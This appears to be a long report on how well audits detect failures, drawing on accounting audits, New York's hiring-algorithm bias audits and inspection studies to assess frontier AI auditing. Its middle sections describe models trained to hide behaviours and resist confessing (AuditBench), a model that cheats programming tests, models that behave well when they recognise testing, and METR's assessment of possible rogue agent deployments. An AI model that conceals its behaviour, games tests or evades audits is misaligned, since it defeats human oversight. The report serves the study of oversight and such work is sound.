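The share caught fell from about one in five to about one in 26. Smaller audit firms showed a similar decline. This is good evidence that auditors were detecting or reporting fewer of the weaknesses that existed.

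Both rows of the table fell by a factor of slightly more than five between 2005 and 2010, so a fall in detection could account for the whole decline in adverse opinions. But that calculation assumes that auditors detect weaknesses equally well at all companies. It would also mean that half of all clients had material weaknesses in each year (10.0 divided by 19.9, and 1.9 divided by 3.8), which is hard to believe. Companies that misstate their accounts probably have weaknesses that are unusually hard to spot, or auditors who are unusually lax. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than the levels. Rice and Weber's higher figure of about 32% for a similar group came from a narrower sample, which excluded repeat corrections and companies that didn't admit to a control weakness.

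It is less clear how much of the fall AS5 caused. Adverse opinions rose again between 2010 and 2013 while AS5 remained in force, after PCAOB inspectors began to examine this part of auditors' work more closely. So the standard's wording didn't keep detection at its 2010 level. Plausibly, AS5 allowed auditors to do less, and many did less until inspectors checked. AS5 also significantly reduced costs, according to research cited by DeFond and Lennox.

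Adverse opinions remain a poor guide to audit quality. PCAOB's *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control* calls the data "noisy". Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, a software vendor's review of twenty years of reports, attributes about a third of the recent decline in adverse reports to a collapse in filings by SPACs, shell companies that raise money to buy private businesses. SEC guidance in 2021 had pushed the adverse rate for most SPACs above 70%.

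### New York's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must commission an audit every year and post a summary of the results on their websites.

Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate one narrow metric, the impact ratio. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 21 of 100 women (21%). The impact ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. They must calculate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. US officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law doesn't require employers to reach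 that figure or to stop using a biased tool.

The city set the metric, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors must decide for themselves how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers have even more freedom, because the law covers a tool only if an employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit. According to *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners and experts, industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

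*Null Compliance* (2024) found that few employers posted audits. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The final count was 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 of the required notices to job applicants (3%). Among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted reports. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody outside the companies knows how many were using a tool that the law covers. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

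Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that employers posted were below 0.8. But auditors told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because it could help someone sue. In those cases the auditor may have found the bias and told the client, but the public never saw the results it was entitled to see.

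*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 44 reports on 116 audits, and found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That looks worse than the earlier figure but doesn't contradict it, because the earlier figure counted individual ratios, not audits. The nine low ratios in the earlier study could be spread over as many as nine of its 13 distinct reports.

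Gerchick and colleagues also found that an audit could follow the rules and still have little chance of exposing bias. If an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use test data. Some auditors had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so those audits could not show how the tool treats real people.

Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme possibilities for each group:

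selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

For example, suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Asian and 50% of the most selected group, giving a reported impact ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown race are all Asian, the true selection rate for Asian applicants could be anything from 45/150 to 95/150, which puts the ratio between 0.6 and 1.27. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could actually be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share falls to 28%.

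### The State Comptroller's second look

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential issues.

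The second look works as a backcheck on the department. If its one finding was among the Comptroller's 17, the department caught at most about 6% of them. This is a rough figure, since the 17 are potential violations that nobody has fully investigated. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that they concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, data and methods, and public posting. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out many of these audits.)

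The department took its 32 companies from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so the comparison left out employers that should have posted one and hadn't. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for seeking out violations without waiting for complaints.

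### Do detailed standards turn audits into checklists?

Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The argument is that a detailed standard directs auditors' attention to the items on its list. Companies prepare for those items, and auditors who have ticked every box can defend themselves if something goes wrong. They therefore have little reason to look for failures that nobody thought to list, and those failures go unnoticed.

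Audits under Local Law 144 provide some support for this argument. Nearly every audit Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the groups the law names, so the legal minimum had in practice become the maximum. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing.

The opposing view is that without detailed rules, auditors and their clients choose easy scopes. New York's experience supports this at least as strongly. The law's scope was vague, and employers used that to exempt themselves. The rules on choosing data were also loose. *Auditing Work* quotes an auditor who said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent. Too much box-ticking doesn't seem to explain the poor results of the city's enforcement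 department either, since DLA Piper notes that its staff had a formal enforcement workbook and didn't use it.

With AS5, the PCAOB removed detail and gave auditors more discretion, hoping to improve detection, but detection got worse on average. This is also some evidence against the idea that less detailed standards help auditors find more, though it isn't a clean test, because the threshold for a finding and the intensity of inspection changed over the same period.

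Whether auditors find more failures with a checklist or in an open-ended audit depends partly on how many of the failures that matter are on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors with a checklist find 70% of listed failures and 10% of unlisted ones, while auditors without one find 35% of both. If 60 of 100 failures are of listed kinds, auditors with the checklist find 46 (42 listed and 4 unlisted), and those without it find 35. If AI changes and only 30 of the 100 are still of listed kinds, auditors with the checklist find 28, fewer than the 35 found without it. At these rates, the checklist is better as long as it covers more than about 42% of failures.

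AI systems change quickly, so a fixed list could fall below that line sooner than it would in accounting. Updating the list can also cause problems. New York's regulators changed the metric for scoring tools from the average to the median partway through, which one auditor said caused delays and extra work. Still, *Auditing Work* reports that several auditors valued having a compulsory standard metric, and one stressed that it must suit its purpose. Groves counts the standard test among the law's few successes.

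The evidence favours detailed rules on scope, data and disclosure, where companies have the strongest reasons to exploit vagueness, and looser rules on how auditors search. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which auditors follow a standard process but choose their own methods and metrics and can widen the scope as problems emerge. A government could test the idea by planting faults, including some that a detailed checklist doesn't mention, and comparing teams given that checklist with teams given only objectives.

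## What auditors are allowed to see

Auditors' access limits what they can detect, and developers decide how much access to give, except where a law or code requires more. Even a team with a well-designed checklist will find little if it can only type questions into a chat window.

### Black-box, white-box and documentary access

An auditor with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs, but can't see how the model produced them. An auditor with white-box access can also examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer), and can change the model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further). Grey-box access lies in between, and might include the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Documentary access covers sources of information other than the model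 itself, such as training data, code, internal test results, incident reports and staff.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading systems had only black-box access and a few high-level documents.

Auditors can't try every input. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments has about 10^47 possible inputs that are just ten words or fragments long. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they will probably miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. A developer who knows the auditors' questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. And auditors who see only the final output can't test the model separately from its safety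 filters, so if they get a refusal, they don't know whether the model would have refused without the filters.

White-box access gives auditors better ways to search. They can calculate which small change to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of trying changes blindly. Some of the resulting inputs look like gibberish that a person would be unlikely to think of. Auditors can also fine-tune the model to see whether an ability that safety training suppressed comes back. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples has almost entirely undone the safety training of some large language models.

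White-box evidence can even support a claim that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' political views. Black-box access only lets the auditor collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander, while white-box access lets them check whether its activations contain any sign that the user is conservative or liberal. If there is no such sign, the model has no information about the user's politics with which to pander. Methods for reading activations are still imperfect, though, so an auditor who finds no sign can't be certain that there is none.

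Documents help auditors decide where to look. If auditors know that a model was trained on ratings from one narrow group of people, they can test for that group's biases. If they know which tests the company has already run, they can run different ones. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

| Access | Failures it can expose | Failures likely to stay hidden |
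|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Harmful answers that ordinary or hostile questions bring out | Behaviour with a rare trigger; abilities that safety training or filters mask |
| White-box | Abilities that return after fine-tuning; weaknesses that only odd-looking inputs trigger | Misleading company claims; bad procedures |
| Documentary | Cherry-picked test results; flawed data; warnings that managers ignored | Behaviour that nobody at the company has noticed or recorded |

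### Access levels and testing times

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels. Each combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it. These levels describe only what the auditors have to work with, unlike Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, which describe a whole audit.

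| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training and with filters off | Topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions; company statements about its own tests; how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning and word probabilities | Adds detailed test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | Big jumps in capability |
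| AL3 | Adds activations and full access to the filters | Adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, or when the release decision depends on the audit |

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was clearly within companies' reach. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

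Extra access of one kind can partly make up for a lack of another. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. An auditor who can only ask the question needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An auditor who can see word probabilities can read off the 0.1% after a single attempt. But this substitution has limits. A complete set of documents is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that the company doesn't know about, and a team with one week won't have time to read them all.

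Outside evaluators have commonly had one week to test a frontier model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the time they had before each release, but only where somebody disclosed it, so the list may not be representative. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and the blogger spot-checked it.

| Release | Evaluator | Time |
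|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
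| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | 8 days |

Only the GPT-5 evaluation came close to twenty business days, or four weeks. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take too long to develop.

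Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests, and have no time to build new ones or repeat those that go wrong. These evaluators tend to find only the obvious problems. But a longer audit can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much during it that the auditors end up testing a different model from the one the public gets. Nobody has measured how much the detection rate rises with each extra week, so the 20-day norm is based on judgement.

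### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how much different tools help. For the study, 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in certain settings. One model gives researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy.

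Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. They taught the behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. To teach concealment, they trained every model on answers that gave nothing away, and half the models were trained with a method that also penalised confessions. They report that models taught from documents initially confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, but to only about 2% after the training that penalised confessions.

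The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model being audited and set that model's standing instructions, and in most settings it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it could make up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another AI model judged any of them right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model in each of 13 settings, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

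| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's answer begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

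The best tool, text completion, is black-box. It removes the chat format, so the model continues a piece of text and may reveal things it has learned not to say as an assistant. The agent gained nothing from text completion when it had to write the texts itself, but it did much better when a helper model wrote a wide variety of them, ran them all and returned the results. Ordinary chat products don't let users remove the chat format or write the start of the model's answer, so outside auditors would need the developer's permission for these tools even though they reveal nothing about the weights.

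White-box tools had mixed results. The five that Sheshadri and colleagues tried included sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recognisable concepts, and activation oracles, models that describe another model's activations in words. Among models trained with no penalty for confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned from documents, but left it at about 34% on those that had learned from conversations. On models trained to conceal their behaviour by penalising confessions, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

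White-box tools could still be decisive for individual models. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent caught this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. However, two of the black-box tools with helpers each caught it in 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had that model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on that clue.

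The 58.0% average also hides a wide spread. Text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Since the four groups are the same size, it must have averaged only about 31% on the other two:

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4

The tool that makes models continue documents works best on models that learned from documents. The hardest group of models had learned from conversations and been through the penalties. On that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than plain chat. Nobody knows which group real frontier models most resemble.

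AuditBench only partly undermines Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access. Its white-box tools read or adjust activations, but the agent couldn't fine-tune the models or calculate which inputs would make them fail, and Casper and colleagues rely heavily on both techniques. In a blinded test of hidden capabilities by the UK AI Security Institute, more access raised correct classifications from one in five to two in five.

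### Why evidence doesn't always become a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked what each tool produced without the agent. Tools that reliably surfaced evidence of the hidden behaviour often failed to improve the agent's success rate, a pattern the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap". In the terms used here, the tool raised exposure, but the agent either didn't look or didn't recognise what it had found.

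The agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose the opening words of the model's answer, it often picked words the model would probably have produced anyway.

Some tools distracted the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. When the agent had summaries from Petri, it questioned the model only about a third as often. It became better at spotting a model that defers to users even when they are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at spotting one that withholds information from users who might harm animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

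At other times the agent had the clue but misread it. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passes the tests without solving the task. A sparse autoencoder found a concept related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue to the cheating, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes increasingly peppy during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

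If human auditors behave at all like this agent, a legal right to white-box access could lower the detection rate, because auditors might spend scarce days on tools they can't use well. But they may do better than the agent. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. The gap might also narrow with a more capable AI investigator, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at the time of the test.

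The success rates don't predict how well audits of frontier AI would do. Llama 3.3 70B is small and old by the standards of late 2026. The hidden behaviours were planted, and planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. The agent could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, and every model had something to find, so the test doesn't measure false alarms. A real auditor who reported ten suspicions to catch one failure would soon lose readers' trust. The 16 runs per model make the results for these models fairly precise, but with only 14 behaviours, a different set could easily change the ranking of the tools.

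### What METR saw inside the companies

AuditBench says nothing about documentary access. The best evidence on that is a series of assessments by METR in 2026.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning they write before answering, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against attempts to shut them down. An auditor with access only to public models could not have assessed this properly,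 because the answer depended on unreleased models and on how closely staff monitored them.

The companies had no right to veto the report, which METR describes as an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could make redactions, or withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected how hard it pushed back. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Voluntary access may therefore have increased what METR could see while limiting what it reported.

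METR's access varied between its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For the August section on misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They could assess its reasoning but had little else to check it against. For the February section on automated research, METR also used other non-public material. Besides the miscounted answer, METR criticised the staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

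The autumn assessment went further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees on the work between 12 August and 29 October. That is more than 50 working days, though METR was studying the company's research and not racing to test one model before its release. The data included training compute, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, as METR explains in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI.)

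METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. One piece of evidence was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

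The scores of unreleased models mattered here. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up apart from a single jump, but he thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included. Deep access still left some questions open. METR got 1.4 instead of 1.9 when it included models from all developers. The difference might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

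METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In Anthropic's defence, its private report also described the central estimate as more likely too high than too low. METR could raise the issue only because it had both versions. A regulator could require auditors to make the same comparison at every company, at little cost and without giving anyone access to a model's weights.

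Anthropic's redactions prevent the public from checking most of METR's reasoning about the acceleration. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same files might have reached a somewhat different conclusion.

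### People or documents?

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. Employees know which of a thousand files matters, what a metric leaves out and which problems nobody wrote down, and auditors can ask them follow-up questions. A company could obstruct an audit by handing over everything, which may be more than the auditors can work through. Similarly, AuditBench's agent did worse when given some of the extra material.

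Anthropic's current arrangement with METR makes such conversations easier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

METR found the miscounted survey answer in data and the understated acceleration by comparing texts, so its work doesn't show that talking to employees is more useful than reading documents. Employees may not know about a failure, and those who do may be careful about what they tell an outsider, but nobody could have tailored a document to an audit that started after they wrote it. Interviews are probably most useful for deciding which records to request, and records for checking what employees said. Auditors with only one of the two will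 miss failures that the other would have exposed.

### Security, trade secrets and secure access

Developers have good reasons to worry about deeper access. A thief with a model's weights could run it without safeguards. Even word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with a version that lacks safety training could use it to plan a cyberattack, and that people who audit several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Protecting against these risks also takes staff time.

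An auditor that holds the secrets of several AI companies is a tempting target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident compromised sensitive information, but it considered both near-misses.

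Casper and colleagues reply that a company's own employees may be a bigger risk, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. That is a fair comparison, but auditors still add to the total risk. How much they add depends on how they get their access.

The developer could keep the model on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses through a controlled interface. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box access", because auditors can do nearly everything except copy the weights. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the real one. Such interfaces are hard to design because some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. The developer therefore needs a way to object to a request, and somebody has to decide whether the objection is valid.

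Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. Financial auditors already sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Charnock and colleagues would add accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an auditor opens, and access limited to what each auditor's role requires. Cryptographic methods might eventually let auditors verify facts about a model without seeing it, but they are still too slow and awkward for large computations.

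The security argument is strongest against handing over weights and much weaker against the types of access that have worked best so far. Text completion reveals little about a model's design. A private risk report is sensitive, but stealing it wouldn't give anyone a working model. A government could start by guaranteeing auditors records, interviews, special black-box tools and at least four weeks to work, and require white-box access through secure interfaces for the most dangerous models. Fine-tuning would be a good first white-box method, since some companies have already let outsiders do it.

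Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to publishing evidence than to showing it to auditors. Anthropic argues that it can't make all its safety-relevant information public, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, and that outside evaluators should see it and publish reasoned conclusions instead. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a problem with relying on conclusions. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk that humans lose control of AI, so other researchers need the evidence itself to work out what good standards would look like. (Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.)

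A government could avoid part of this conflict by requiring companies to let its experts read the unredacted report. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain METR's full assessment, by subpoena if necessary. Officials could then check the reasoning without giving the data to rival developers, although they would have to protect it at least as well as METR does.

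## What more money, staff and testing buy

Once auditors have access to a model, a government can fund extra tests, a second audit, more auditors or better auditor training. How much the detection rate rises depends mostly on whether the money goes toward finding failures that auditors would otherwise have missed.

### How many tests it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a failure occurs at random in a share p of a model's runs. A single test misses it with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so

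P(seen at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 runs, an auditor who runs 10,000 tests has only a 63% chance of seeing it, because it may turn up twice in one batch of 10,000 and never in the next. Running 20,000 tests raises the chance to 86%, and running about 30,000 raises it to 95%, so each extra batch adds less than the one before.

As a rule of thumb, auditors need about 3/p tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability p in each test. A failure that occurs once in a million tests therefore takes about 3 million tests to find. Failures that rare can still matter, because a model that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce this one about 100 times a day.

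Whether 3 million tests are affordable depends on the type of test. The prices below are invented, at one cent for a short question and $5 for a long task that an AI agent carries out on a computer.

| How often the failure occurs | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost at 1 cent a test | Cost at $5 a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 runs | About 3,000 | $30 | $15,000 |
| Once in 10,000 runs | About 30,000 | $300 | $150,000 |
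| Once in a million runs | About 3 million | $30,000 | $15 million |

After 30,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure occurs less than once in 10,000 runs, but still can't rule out a rate of one in a million.

These figures are optimistic. Thirty thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent tests. A person or program also has to recognise the failure among the outputs. If the grading program misses 40% of real failures, the auditor needs 5 million tests instead of 3 million. If it wrongly flags one normal answer in 1,000, 3 million tests will produce about 3,000 false alarms alongside about three real failures.

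### Choosing tests instead of adding them

Suppose the failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs arises only in conversations about one topic, which make up 1% of all conversations. Within that topic it occurs once in 100 runs, so about 300 tests give a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor who suspects ten topics could test each one 300 times and run only a tenth of the 30,000 tests needed with random testing.

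Even an uncertain guess about which topic to test improves the chance of finding a failure. An auditor who can run only 300 tests and has a 50% chance of picking the right topic has about a 48% chance of seeing the failure, compared with 3% if the tests are spread at random. But if the auditor picks the wrong topic, no number of tests on it will reveal the failure. This is one reason incident reports and conversations with staff can help more than a larger computing budget.

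*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants, but the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random rather than choosing the plants itself. The plants in this group complied only slightly more than the others.

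Duflo and colleagues suspect that the random visits were poorly targeted, since they found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

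The factor of three comes from a model the researchers fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the experimental result. The experiment also measured how plants behaved, which depends on penalties as well as detection. Operators who expect no punishment have little reason to clean up, however often inspectors catch them.

Targeting inspections can also increase coverage. Suppose that 100 plants have 100 violations between them and that the ten dirtiest have 50 of these. Inspecting those ten gives inspectors a chance to find half of all violations, while inspecting ten plants at random gives them a chance to find about a tenth. An AI regulator would face the same choice if it could afford to audit only a few of the many models on the market.

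The regulator in Gujarat targeted its inspections well even though its information on pollution was poor, and Duflo and colleagues think that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI regulator might know even less at first about which developers to worry about. Keeping some audits random would make sense, because a regulator that looks only where it expects trouble can't discover that its expectations are wrong.

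### What a second audit adds

Money can also buy a second opinion. Take an audit that finds 35% of failures, about the success rate of AuditBench's agent when it could only chat. A second, independent audit at the same rate finds 35% of the 65% that the first one missed, so together they find

1 − (1 − 0.35)² = 58%

The second audit adds 23 percentage points and a third would add 15. If each costs $500,000, within the range Brundage and colleagues give for their lowest assurance level, the first audit costs about $14,000 per percentage point, the second $22,000 and the third $34,000.

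The gain is smaller if the auditors share blind spots. Suppose half of all failures are invisible to every method that the auditors have, and each audit finds 70% of the other half. Each audit on its own still finds 35% overall, but now

combined detection rate = 0.5 × (1 − 0.3^n)

for n audits, which can never exceed 50%.

| Number of audits | All failures equally visible | Half the failures invisible |
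|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 58% | 46% |
| 3 | 73% | 49% |
| 5 | 88% | Just under 50% |

A regulator that had commissioned only one audit couldn't tell which column described its situation. After the third audit, it might notice that the latest report contained almost nothing new. In the right-hand column, half the failures would still be undetected, even though the lack of new findings would look reassuring.

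A weaker second auditor can therefore be the better choice if it works differently. Suppose the second team reads the company's records instead of testing the model, and finds 40% of the failures that no test can reveal but none of the others. It detects only 20% of all failures, but the two teams together find 55%, compared with 46% for two teams that both test the model.

Some failures may be undetectable at present by any combination of audit teams. Running more tests won't expose a model that behaves well whenever it recognises one. To detect such failures, a government would have to fund research into new methods, and nobody can say in advance how much that would raise detection rates.

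### Training, experience and tired inspectors

The formulas treat an audit's detection rate as fixed, but it also depends on who does the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing firm did the audits between 2004 and 2009 for companies checking on their suppliers. Its auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

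Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory by different teams. The firm told them it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. If so, differences between teams should mostly reflect the auditors rather than the factories, although the researchers couldn't rule out other causes.

| Difference between audit teams | Change in violations reported |
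|---|---|
| Most highly trained member has taken one more of the firm's courses | 0.14 more (about 2%) |
| All women, compared with all men | 6% more |
| Men and women, compared with all men | 7% more |
| At least one member has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |

Seven extra courses in skills such as spotting manipulated payrolls were associated with auditors finding about one more violation per audit. If the average factory really had 13 violations, finding one more would raise the detection rate from 50% to 58%. Graduate degrees made no significant difference, but experience did, with each extra year at the firm adding less than the one before.

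The results on gender may be specific to factory audits. Women probably made up most of the workforce in many of these factories, and they may have spoken more openly to female auditors. AI audits may likewise depend partly on whom a developer's employees are willing to talk to.

Reported violations also fell with repeat audits. After allowing for who was on the team, factories had 0.9 fewer at their second audit than at their first, and 2.8 fewer by their fourth. They may have fixed what the auditors had found, learned what to hide, or both. We can't tell which from the number of reported violations.

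Even a skilled inspector is less thorough at some times of day than at others. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed 12,017 food safety inspections by 86 inspectors at 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. They compared visits by the same inspector to the same business. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, and 5.07% fewer when a visit might keep them past their usual finishing time.

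The effect is modest. These inspectors would cite about 6% fewer violations at their third inspection of the day than at their first, and they averaged fewer than two inspections a day. Ibanez and Toffel checked the order of visits against each business's previous results and found almost no tendency to visit the dirtiest kitchens first, which might otherwise have explained the drop.

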